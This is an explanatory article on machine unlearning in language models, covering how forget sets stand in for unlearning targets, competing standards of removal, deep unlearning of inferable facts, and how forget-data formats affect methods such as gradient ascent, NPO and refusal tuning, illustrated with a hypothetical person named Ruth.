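# Constructing Forget Sets and Defining the Target of Unlearning in Language Models

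## What an unlearning target is and how a forget set stands in for it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds some knowledge or shows some behaviour, without training a new model. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, and researchers asked what that right could mean for a model that had already learned from the data. People now also want to remove copyrighted books and knowledge useful for making weapons from large language models, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it. The *unlearning target* is whatever should be gone from the model after unlearning. The *forget set* is the set of examples used in the training step that removes the target.

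Suppose Ruth asks the company behind a chatbot to stop its model from revealing facts about her: the town she lives in, the hospital where she works as a nurse, and an illness she once had. If she were writing to a search engine, she would list the web addresses she objected to, and the company could drop them from its results. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google receives about 47,000 such de-listing requests a month. A language model has no index entry for Ruth. It holds associations between a person, a property and a value (Ruth, employer, the hospital), which are spread across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and don't record which documents they came from. Staufer objects that unlearning methods presuppose a forget set and leave open which personal data the model has memorised.

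Ruth's letter does not specify which examples belong in the forget set. They could be every training document that names her, only the documents about her, or only the sentences that state the three facts. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for images: a request to delete images of one person may or may not cover family photographs, or photographs in which the person is in the background. The form of the examples can also vary. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes some methods that train on a biographical passage about the person and others that train on questions about the person paired with refusals. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *forget set curation* for the step of turning a request into the data that an unlearning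 algorithm receives.

It is unsettled whether the law requires the company to do any of this. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Article 17 can sometimes apply to personal data inside a model. According to Staufer, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that language models do not store personal data in their weights. The European Data Protection Board holds that models trained on such data cannot always be considered anonymous. A company that decides to act faces the same technical problem under either reading.

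### The training objective

Most methods that change the model's weights solve some version of one minimisation problem, here in the form that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) give in *Simplicity Prevails*, with slightly simpler notation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, D_f is the forget set, and D_r is the *retain set*, the examples used to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. 𝔼 is an average over the examples x in a set. The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model no longer handles a forget example well, and the retain loss ℓ_r is low when it handles a retain example well. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the second average counts relative to the first.

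The expression has no term for the target. It specifies what Ruth wants removed only through D_f and what must stay only through D_r. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit by defining the forget set as data that approximates the domain to be removed. For example, training can lower the forget loss on "Ruth works at St Anne's" by making the hospital's name less likely after Ruth's, or by making it less likely everywhere. Only the retain set discourages the broader change, and it does so reliably only if it contains text about the hospital.

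Six update methods recur in this literature. They differ mainly in the forget loss.

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights so that the model's prediction error on the forget set goes up.
- NPO (negative preference optimisation), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treats each forget example as a rejected answer and lowers its probability relative to the one the original model gave it.
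- SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, keeps that idea but drops the comparison with the original model.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), in the description that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random vector while holding its activations on retain text where they were.
- UNDIAL, the method of Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) in *UNDIAL*, trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the score of each token (a word or piece of a word) that it should forget.
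- ELM (erasure of language memory), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) set out in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, trains the model to write about a concept as a novice would instead of an expert, using the model's own probabilities to tell the two apart.

Much of the work on these losses tries to fix problems with gradient ascent, whose forget loss is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the forget text. If the model gives the hospital's name a probability of 0.9, the loss is about −0.11. At a probability of 0.01 it is about −4.6, and it can keep falling without limit long after the fact can no longer be retrieved. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general ability then drops quickly to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks on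 examples that the model has already unlearned. But a more stable loss still takes D_f as given, so it cannot make up for a forget set that contains the wrong examples.

### Three meanings of "removed"

Researchers use the word "removed" for at least three different results, and Ruth might be content with one and not another.

The strictest statistical standard compares the model with a *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch without the forget data. Because training involves chance, a training set D yields a distribution of possible models. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning as successful if the distribution of unlearned models lies within a tolerance τ of the distribution that training on D without the forget set would have produced. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this and give other goals other names. The standard covers more than statements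 of fact. If a company trained a model on mathematical reasoning data it had no right to use, blocking the original problems would not be enough, since the data may also have improved the model's general mathematical ability.

A requester may care more about whether anyone can get the information out of the model than about how the model was produced. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) formalizes this as a requirement that, for any query x and any fact k on the list of facts to forget, the probability that the model's answer reveals k stays below a small tolerance ε, while the model's general capability stays about the same. Nobody can try every query, so testing can show that a model violates this requirement but can't prove that it meets it.

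*Suppression* is the least demanding target. It requires only that the model stop producing something under ordinary prompting, whether or not the knowledge has left its weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks behavioural suppression lowest, below weakening the model's internal representations and below true forgetting, which would have to hold even against an attacker who has the weights. The survey classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression.

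The easiest option is to train the model to decline questions about Ruth. The model then passes a test made of direct questions, but Yoon and colleagues collect evidence that such results are brittle. Paraphrases and questions in other languages often bring the content back, and so can a little further training or storing the weights at lower numerical precision. A reworded question may therefore be enough to reveal her employer's name.

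If the company retrains without any document that names Ruth, the new model meets the retraining standard by construction, but it may still expose her. Bogen and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which all of a person's data has been removed, but the training set still covers other people who resemble them. A user enters publicly known facts about the person, such as an address and demographic details, and the model generalises from the others to produce an accurate statement about the person's health. The paper does not estimate how often a language model would guess right, but the example is enough to show that the two standards differ. Such guesses also make a score of zero on questions about Ruth a poor sign of retraining equivalence, since a retrained model that knows her town has one hospital will sometimes name it.

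Suppression can also stop a model from using a fact given in its prompt, whereas a model that had never learned the fact could read it there. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* by unlearning facts about fictitious authors with six methods and then supplying the missing fact in the prompt. On one small model, Gemma-2B-IT, the unlearned versions lost between 15.5% and 100% of the original performance on this task, and the version unlearned with RMU answered one question by repeating the syllable "den". Ruth would run into this problem if she pasted in her own CV and asked for help with it. The runs lasted up to 20 passes over the data, compared with a customary 5, which may have made the damage worse. However, forgetting does not seem to require this damage. When Peng and colleagues added a third term to the objective, rewarding correct answers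 whenever the prompt contained the fact, the average score on that model rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, and direct recall of the forgotten facts changed by only about two percentage points.

The meaning of an unlearning test result therefore depends on the standard used. Yoon and colleagues note that, of four widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE include a retrained reference model, while RWKU and WMDP have none and so measure suppression.

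### Deleting data and controlling outputs

Bogen and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the assumption that deleting data from a model's training set controls what the model can produce. Deletion removes discrete items before training begins, but the model's outputs depend on patterns it learns from all the remaining data. Their clearest real example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. The training set included no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. When asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model produced recognisable likenesses. Similarly, a model may still generate a deleted phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general.

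Controlling a model's outputs does not delete the data either. A filter that blocks Ruth's address has to recognise the address, so the company may need to keep the information she asked it to erase. Whether she needs removal or suppression depends on her complaint. If she objects that the company used her data without consent, removing the data may fully resolve it, even if the model can still infer things about her from other people's data. If she objects to strangers learning about her illness, removal may not help, and she may want suppression instead. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted suppression in response to a request to Google, requiring Google to hide search results in the relevant countries without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

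The retrained reference is defined relative to a forget set, so it cannot show that the forget set was the right one. If the company finds half of the documents about Ruth and retrains without them, the resulting model matches its reference perfectly but may still reveal where she lives. Bogen and colleagues point out that even retraining, which researchers often call the "gold standard" of unlearning, requires someone to first decide what to exclude, and that this choice is difficult and may be arbitrary. Yoon and colleagues accept that many requests, such as "forget Stephen King", are hard to turn into a precise set, but they treat these as policy questions that fall outside unlearning. This keeps the terms clear, but it means that Ruth's request remains a policy question until somebody has chosen the examples.

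### Real and ideal forget sets

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, give the boundary problem a formal shape. Their *real* forget set contains only verbatim samples from the training corpus D that match the request. Their *ideal* forget set adds every other text that carries the same information:

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \,\cup\, \{\,x' \notin D \;\mid\; \exists\, x \in D_f^{\text{real}},\; x' \sim x\,\}$$

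The sign ∼ means "semantically equivalent to", which here covers both paraphrases and logical entailments. The real set matches the retraining standard, because a company can only delete what is in the corpus. The ideal set is closer to the requirement that no wording should draw the information out.

Nobody can write down the ideal set. Building it would often require access to the full training corpus, which few people outside the developer have. There are also too many possible rewordings to list. A ten-word sentence with three choices for each word has 59,049 versions, not counting translations or changes in structure. Whether a text belongs in the set can also depend on what else the model knows. "The nurse who won the county chess title works at St Anne's" identifies Ruth only to a reader who knows that she won the title. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned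 "Paris is the capital of France" should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The definition does not specify how far entailment should extend.

The ideal set can also miss facts about Ruth, because every member must restate some text in the real set. If no training document mentions her illness, the real and ideal sets for that fact are both empty, although the model may still infer the illness in the way Bogen and colleagues describe.

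Xu and colleagues treat the ideal set as a concept and still use retraining without the real set as the most feasible reference. For training, they have a language model write a synthetic forget set that approximates the ideal one. Any forget set used in practice is likewise a sample from which the method must generalise. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which deals with hazardous knowledge, describes the aim as unlearning a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples, and cautions that a misspecified distribution leads to deleting too little or too much. Deleting too little is *under-forgetting*, as when Ruth's employer survives in a wording or a related fact that the examples missed. Deleting too much is *over-forgetting*, as when the model loses the hospital or other nurses with her surname. The retain set gives the objective some protection against over-forgetting, but the objective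 has no comparable protection against omissions from D_f. An omitted fact disappears only if training on the other examples also removes it.

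## The size of the target: a record, a fact, a person or a whole domain

Ruth might want the model to unlearn one newspaper article about her, one fact from it, or everything it has learned about her. Other requests concern an event or a whole domain such as cybersecurity. The size of the target determines what counts as successful unlearning and what the model must retain.

| Target | What counts as success | What must survive |
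|---|---|---|
| A record: one article about Ruth | The model behaves as if it had never trained on the article | Everything that other documents support, even if the article states it too |
| A fact: Ruth works at St Anne's | No wording draws the fact out and, on a strict reading, nobody can derive it from the model's other answers | Other facts about Ruth, and the hospital |
| An event: a fire at the hospital | The model reveals none of the facts that make up the event | The hospital's history before and after the fire |
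| A person: Ruth | The model neither describes her nor gives her name in answer to a description | Her town, her profession and people who share her name |
| A domain: cybersecurity | The model does no better than one that never trained on the subject | Neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary programming |

### Deleting a record need not delete a fact

When the target is a record, a model retrained without that record gives an exact standard. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose calling the goal of matching this model "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for removing everything the forget set exemplifies, including examples nobody listed. Yoon and colleagues do nearly the opposite, reserving "unlearning" for matching a retrained model.

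How far the two goals diverge depends on how much the model owes to the record. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score, here in slightly simpler notation:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{x_i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

A(D) is the distribution of models that training on the data D produces, and f(x_i) = y_i means that a model f gives the right answer on example i. Suppose models trained with the article name Ruth's employer correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it 93% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.02, so a perfect deletion of the article should barely change the model, which will still name St Anne's. Removing the fact would take a much larger change. Duplicates produce the same result. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites work in which near-copies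 of a deleted record preserved the model's behaviour even after exact retraining.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, sort the facts in a deleted document into three categories:

- *Shared facts* appear in more than one source.
- *Unique facts* appear only in the deleted source, and a model retrained without that source gets them wrong.
- *Inferred facts* also appear only in the deleted source, but the retrained model still gets them right, because it can work them out from what it learned elsewhere.

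"Right" means that the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than it gives plausible wrong answers on average. This cutoff is lenient, so some inferred facts may be lucky guesses. Nobody can separate unique from inferred facts by reading the documents, because the division depends on what a retrained model does. A company that deletes an article about Ruth therefore can't tell in advance which of the article's facts the model will lose.

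Ghosal and colleagues tested the division on a one-billion-parameter model that they trained on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each article used a set of neurons shared by all articles, plus its own small selection from a separate pool. Facts found in many articles tended to be stored in the shared neurons, and facts found in only one article in that article's own neurons, so the researchers could imitate deleting an article by switching off its own neurons. Unique facts then largely disappeared, while shared and inferred facts survived, much as in a model retrained without the articles. The main comparison used 200 shared facts and 200 facts that each appeared in only one article. The paper doesn't report how common each category is in Wikipedia.

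Methods that update an ordinary model after training are bad at removing the facts unique to one document while keeping those it shares with others. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five documents about 120 fictitious professors. Sixty profiles appeared in all five documents, in different styles, and each document had 12 profiles of its own. Answers to questions about the profiles were scored out of 100 by overlap with the correct answer. Retraining without one document cut the score on its unique profiles from 83.8 to 5.2, while the score on the shared profiles was still 98.3. Nine unlearning setups scored between 24.3 and 55.1 on the unique profiles and between 33.5 and 74.0 on the shared ones, so every setup removed less of the unique knowledge and lost more of the shared knowledge than retraining did. The stopping rule explains some of the damage, because each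 run continued until the score for knowledge unique to the kept documents had fallen below 70. However, in eight of the nine setups the shared facts lost a clearly larger proportion of their score than that knowledge did.

Shared facts can also distort an evaluation. If a test covers everything in the deleted document, a model that correctly keeps a shared fact appears to have failed. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal* (2025) reports many such false alarms, which fell sharply after the researchers removed questions about facts also in the retain data.

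### Events, people and domains

An event is a group of facts, and how hard it is to unlearn depends on how closely those facts connect to the rest of history. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes four test topics, each defined by a list of target facts. The Salem witch trials are an isolated episode, so a model can forget them with few side effects. The Challenger disaster is harder because facts about the accident are closely connected to facts about the wider mission. Jeung and colleagues give an example in which knowledge of the event should survive. If a newspaper has its report of an earthquake in Tokyo removed, the model should lose the report's wording but still know from Wikipedia that the earthquake happened.

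A request about a person may ask the model to forget everything about them, which researchers call entity-level unlearning, or only certain facts. For complete removal, *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) requires the model to stop producing both the person's name and the attributes connected to it. According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), earlier work found that many methods meant for whole entities still behave as if they were removing only the listed examples. Ruth's letter, which lists a town, an employer and an illness, asks for partial deletion. *FAME* (2025) notes that most benchmarks cannot test partial deletion because it is hard to write questions that isolate one fact about a person without touching another. Two topics in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* try to test it by targeting Steve Jobs's medical history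 and Britney Spears's conservatorship while requiring the model to keep its other knowledge of both people.

A domain contains too many facts to list. Xu and colleagues define the real forget set for a domain using a function φ that assigns every text in the training corpus to one domain. The forget set for cybersecurity, for example, is every text x for which φ(x) is cybersecurity. The difficulty is then in defining φ. An explanation of how firewalls work belongs to both cybersecurity and networking, but φ must assign it to only one, and that assignment determines whether the explanation is in the forget set.

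Triantafillou and colleagues measure success against a model retrained without S_full, the complete set of training examples that show the concept, but the unlearning algorithm receives only a representative part of that set. They cite experiments with corrupted training data in which algorithms designed to delete known records failed catastrophically when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. The definition does not work for the most general abilities. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in images, which a model can learn from so many different examples that no natural S_full exists. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* places such abilities at the far end of a spectrum that starts with simple deductions from information in the training data. A request to remove "cybersecurity" covers much of that spectrum, from the name of a known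 software flaw to the skill of finding new ones.

A clean result for a domain still depends on how the domain's boundary was drawn. Ghosal and colleagues trained a second model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as a single source. With that source switched off, the model matched one trained on the web text alone, both in how well it predicted the books and in how it answered questions about them. But the web text presumably mentions Harry Potter too, so the model trained on it alone may still have learned about the subject without the books.

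### Deep unlearning

A model can match the retrained reference and still reveal a fact that can be inferred from other facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter goal, *deep unlearning*, which counts a fact as forgotten only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain.

They write each fact as a *knowledge triplet* of subject, relation and object, such as (Ruth, child, Tom). Let K be the set of triplets that the model holds, R a set of logical rules, and U the triplets that an unlearning method removes. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that repeated use of the rules can derive from it. The method deeply unlearns a fact k if

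$$k \notin \Omega(K\setminus U,\; R)$$

Suppose Ruth wants the model to forget that Tom is her child. Besides that fact, the model holds six others about her family. Under four rules of the kind that Wu and colleagues use, there are four ways to derive the target:

| Route to "Ruth's child is Tom" | Facts it needs |
|---|---|
| Tom's mother | Tom's mother is Ruth |
| Tom's father | Ruth's husband is Paul, and Tom's father is Paul |
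| The mother of Tom's sister | Tom's sister is Lucy, and Lucy's mother is Ruth |
| Ruth's other child | Tom's sister is Lucy, and Ruth's child is Lucy |

Blocking a route requires removing at least one of the facts it uses. "Tom's mother is Ruth" must be removed because it is enough by itself. Either "Ruth's husband is Paul" or "Tom's father is Paul" must also be removed. Removing "Tom's sister is Lucy" blocks both remaining routes. The smallest solution therefore removes three facts in addition to the target, for example the identities of Tom's mother, father and sister.

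Another solution keeps the fact about Tom's sister and removes both facts linking Lucy to Ruth, which makes four extra deletions in total. Wu and colleagues would call this set minimal too, because putting back any one of its facts would make the target derivable again. A target can have many minimal sets, and some can be larger than others. For more than half of the facts in their test data, they found between 6 and 17 minimal sets.

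That test data describes 100 fictitious people through 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, with 48 rules. Wu and colleagues taught the facts to four models, ranging from GPT2-XL to Llama3-8b, and then used four methods to unlearn 55 family facts one at a time. Recall was the share of a minimal set that the method removed, measured on whichever minimal set it covered best. Accuracy was the share of all facts outside that set that the model still knew. Gradient ascent could remove the target itself without much loss of accuracy, but no method averaged 0.8 on both measures for deep unlearning. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, even though each run targeted a single fact. Some targets required the removal of more than ten facts. The methods trained only on the target, so the experiment tested whether forgetting would spread to the rest of a minimal set,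 not what happens when the forget set includes those facts.

These rules also have exceptions in real life. A woman's husband may have a child from an earlier marriage, so the facts about Tom's father are good evidence but not proof. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) replaced fixed rules with a language model judge, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the facts left in the unlearned model supported the target. The paper tested 200 real facts on each of two models with seven to eight billion parameters. When the judge saw the supporting facts, the measured effect of unlearning was at least 20% smaller in most setups than when the target fact was tested alone, and more than 30% smaller in over half. For example, one model appeared to have forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and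 that company to ownership of the building. The judge could infer the missing fact from those two links.

### Choosing supporting facts with a minimum cut

If unlearning a fact doesn't also remove the facts that support it, a developer can add some of those to the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents DUMIC (deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts), a method for choosing which ones to add.

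DUMIC starts its search at the subject of the target fact. It prompts the model for related facts and collects the people, places and things in the answer. It adds others that a decoding tool finds in the model's intermediate activations but that are missing from the answer. It then prompts the model to check whether each candidate is related to the entity the search has reached, and continues outwards until a chain reaches the object of the target fact or hits a length limit. Another language model then discards chains whose facts do not together support the target fact.

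DUMIC then filters the remaining facts by the model's confidence. It turns each fact into a multiple-choice question with four answers and an "Unknown" option. The fact stays in the graph only if the model picks the right answer with enough confidence, after a correction that brings the model's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. On Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, the search found 3,343 chains for 100 targets. 2,618 of these chains passed the checks, covering 96 of the targets.

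The last step chooses the cheapest set of facts C that breaks every chain P:

$$\min_{C}\; \sum_{t\in C} u(t) \quad\text{such that}\quad C\cap P \neq \varnothing \;\text{ for every chain } P$$

The value u(t) is the model's confidence in fact t before unlearning, so DUMIC tends to remove facts in which the model has low confidence. In Ruth's family, suppose the model has a confidence of 0.9 in "Ruth's husband is Paul" and 0.6 in "Tom's father is Paul". The cut removes the fact about Tom's father. If the model's confidence is 0.8 in "Tom's sister is Lucy" but only 0.3 and 0.4 in the two facts linking Lucy to Ruth, the cut removes those two because their total of 0.7 is lower than 0.8, even though removing the fact about Tom's sister would have been enough. The forget set consists of the targets and the facts in the cut.

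For the evaluation, Wang and colleagues built a separate reference graph from the seven Harry Potter novels. Language models extracted characters and relations from each chapter, merged different names for the same person, and filled in implied relations. This produced 4,122 facts, and the same confidence filter kept only those that the tested model knew. The 100 targets were the known facts with the most supporting chains, which makes them unusually hard to isolate.

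The table shows results for five update methods on Qwen3.5-27B. The first number in each cell measures how far unlearning broke or weakened the supporting chains, where 1 means it broke all of them. The second is the share of neighbouring facts, outside the supporting graph, on which the model's answer did not change.

| Update method | Targets only, 100 examples | Targets only, 236 examples | DUMIC, 236 examples | All supporting facts, 616 examples |
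|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.871 / 0.857 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.871 / 0.863 | 0.936 / 0.781 | 0.937 / 0.742 |
| NPO | 0.794 / 0.889 | 0.893 / 0.870 | 0.926 / 0.777 | 0.965 / 0.647 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.716 / 0.924 | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.854 | 0.869 / 0.817 | 0.905 / 0.780 | 0.946 / 0.652 |
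| Average | 0.759 / 0.890 | 0.844 / 0.866 | 0.915 / 0.795 | 0.952 / 0.672 |

DUMIC raises the average chain score by about 0.16 over the 100-example forget set. A little over half of that gain comes from the larger forget set, as the column with 236 target-only examples shows. Choosing supporting facts adds the remaining 0.07 but lowers neighbouring knowledge by 0.07. Both effects vary a good deal by method. NPO with a retain loss gained 0.167 in chain score and dropped 0.033 in neighbouring knowledge, while plain gradient ascent gained 0.055 and dropped 0.112. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

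The chain score is an imperfect measure of secrecy because it counts a chain as broken when the model gets one of its facts wrong in a multiple-choice question. It does not check whether someone could still extract the target, for instance with multi-hop questions, which require several facts at once. DUMIC also trains directly against the kind of facts that the score measures, so it should have some advantage. The result was weaker with more targets, as the average chain score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search found fewer of the chains behind the additional targets.

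### Deleting facts that nobody asked to delete

An obvious objection to deep unlearning is that it removes facts outside the request. In the DUMIC experiment, 136 of the 236 forget examples were facts that nobody had named as targets. The measure of neighbouring knowledge excludes the supporting graph, so the reported losses are in addition to these deliberate deletions. The accuracy measure of Wu and colleagues also excludes the minimal set. In Ruth's family, the smallest solution can remove the model's knowledge of Tom's mother, father and sister, although Tom did not make the request.

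Some of the deletions are unavoidable, because a route to the target survives unless at least one fact on it is removed. Wei and colleagues found that when a method preserved at least 80% of answers on neighbouring facts, it usually left much of the support for the target in place too, though there were exceptions. In one setup, NPO removed about 94% of the supporting facts on a Llama model and kept 94% of the answers on neighbouring ones. Better update methods may therefore reduce collateral damage to unrelated facts, but not the deliberate deletions, because the definition requires them.

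Whether those deletions are justified depends on the request. If Ruth wants one article deleted, the retrained reference keeps the supporting facts and perhaps the inferred fact as well, so removing them is over-forgetting. If she wants to keep her son's identity from strangers, the deletions may be justified. But deep unlearning covers only facts held in the model. A stranger who already knows that Lucy is Tom's sister can ask the model who Lucy's mother is. Where the supporting facts are public, deleting them removes useful knowledge from the model and adds little secrecy.

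The minimum cut can't be used to make this judgement, because its weights measure the model's confidence in each fact, not how much people would miss it. The identity of Tom's father may have the lowest weight and still be the fact Tom most wants kept. A company using such a method would have to treat the proposed cut as an enlarged unlearning target and have someone approve the additions before training on them.

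## Raw documents, question-answer pairs and paraphrases as forget data

After a company decides which facts about Ruth the model should forget, it has to write them as training text. The forget set can present the fact "Ruth works at St Anne's" within a newspaper passage, as a question and answer, or as several paraphrases. The choice matters because a language model learns and unlearns text one token at a time, and each form puts the hospital's name in a different context.

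For a passage x with tokens x₁ to x_T, gradient ascent lowers the log-probability of the whole passage. For a question q with answer a, developers usually count only the answer:

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \log p(a\mid q)=\sum_{t}\log p(a_t\mid q,\,a_{<t})$$

The subscript < t stands for all the tokens before position t.

| Form | Example | Where the forget loss falls |
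|---|---|---|
| Passage | Ruth won the county chess title and works as a nurse at St Anne's. | Every token |
| Question and answer | Where does Ruth work? St Anne's. | "St Anne's" |
| Question and refusal | Where does Ruth work? I don't know. | "I don't know", which training makes more likely |
| Paraphrases | Ruth is a nurse at St Anne's. St Anne's employs Ruth. | Every token of each sentence |

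The hospital's name makes up two of the 14 words in the passage. Unless the company applies the loss only to selected tokens, most of it falls on ordinary English and on the chess title, which Ruth did not ask to have removed. The paraphrases also differ in whether Ruth or the hospital comes first. Unlearning "St Anne's employs Ruth" makes Ruth's name less likely after the hospital's, but it does not directly make the hospital's name less likely after hers.

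### Which methods can use which form

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO need only text whose probability they can lower, so they work with passages as well as answers. RMU also takes plain text. Its forget loss, as Wang and colleagues write it in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, depends only on the model's activations and does not distinguish questions from answers.

Refusal methods do need that separation. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang et al., 2027) describes one that trains the model to answer forget questions with "I don't know" and never uses the true answer. DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs a question, a refusal as the preferred answer, and the original answer as the rejected one. A newspaper article contains none of these, so someone has to convert it first.

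Some newer methods have different data requirements. For *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) turned the Harry Potter books into 100 questions without answers, then trained the model to imitate how it behaves when told to act as if it had never known the books. For a fair comparison, they trained competing methods on both the raw text and the reformatted questions and answers, and reported the better result for each. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edits activations as RMU does, but needs answers. It finds the change in activations that would make the true answer more likely, then pushes the model in the opposite direction.

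### MUSE and the difference between text and facts

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested raw documents as forget data on two collections. In the news collection, the forget set was 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles and the retain set was 1.6 million tokens of other BBC articles. In the books collection, the forget set was the Harry Potter series and the retain set was articles from a fan wiki about it. For each collection, *MUSE* applied unlearning to a model fine-tuned on both sets and used a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone as the retrained reference.

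MUSE measures two kinds of memory separately. For verbatim memory, the model is given the opening of a forget passage and continues it. For factual memory, it answers questions that GPT-4 wrote from the passages. Both scores use ROUGE, which measures how many words the output shares, in the same order, with the correct text. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the eight methods. The "retained" score is the factual score on the retain set.

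| Model | News: verbatim / factual / retained | Books: verbatim / factual / retained |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 / 63.9 / 55.2 | 99.8 / 59.4 / 66.9 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 / 33.1 / 55.0 | 14.3 / 28.9 / 74.5 |
| NPO | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 / 54.6 / 40.5 | 0 / 0 / 22.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 4.9 / 31.0 / 27.3 | 0 / 0 / 10.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 / 21.2 / 28.3 | 18.0 / 55.7 / 63.6 |

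On the news articles, NPO with a retain loss almost stopped the model from reciting the text but left most of its factual score. "Who's Harry Potter", which adjusts the model's predictions by comparing them with the predictions of a copy trained further on the forget text, did much the same on the books. Using a raw document as forget data can therefore suppress its wording while leaving most of its facts in the model. Gradient ascent with a retain loss brought the factual score for news close to the retrained reference but also halved the retained score.

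These results date from July 2024, and later work has improved on some of them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues ran NPO with a retain loss on the book data and kept the retained score at 57.2, compared with the 22.8 reported in MUSE. Their model's factual score on the forget set was 1.2, while the retrained reference scores 28.9, so by that standard the model had forgotten too much.

Researchers have also criticised the test itself. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements on 360 queries and found poor agreement, since a correct answer in different words can score low and a wrong answer in similar words can score high. *LUME* uses newly generated stories because Harry Potter material also appears in Wikipedia and on social media. Such material also appears in the fan wiki in MUSE's own retain set. Fan and colleagues found that fine-tuning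 a model on the news articles makes it substantially worse at following instructions, even before unlearning starts.

### The same facts in different forms

MUSE trains on documents and tests with questions, but it doesn't vary the form of the forget data. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, come closer to comparing forms. To unlearn 200 famous people, they used plain text about each person for gradient ascent and NPO, and question-answer pairs for refusal tuning and DPO. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell in four kinds of test. One asked the model to spell out its answer character by character, which forces it to use different tokens. The figures are relative falls in that probability for Llama3-8B.

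| Method and forget data | Question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, plain text | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO, plain text | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |
| Refusal tuning, questions | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO, questions | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |

Multiple-choice scores have less room to fall, because a model without the relevant knowledge will still give the right letter some probability. That can't explain the gap between the blanks and the questions, or why refusal tuning did so much worse than gradient ascent on multiple choice. Refusal tuning also cut the probability of correct answers to questions about other subjects by 48%, compared with 8% for gradient ascent. The model had partly learned to refuse questions in general. However, the form of the data and the update method change together, so the comparison cannot show what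 gradient ascent would have done with questions.

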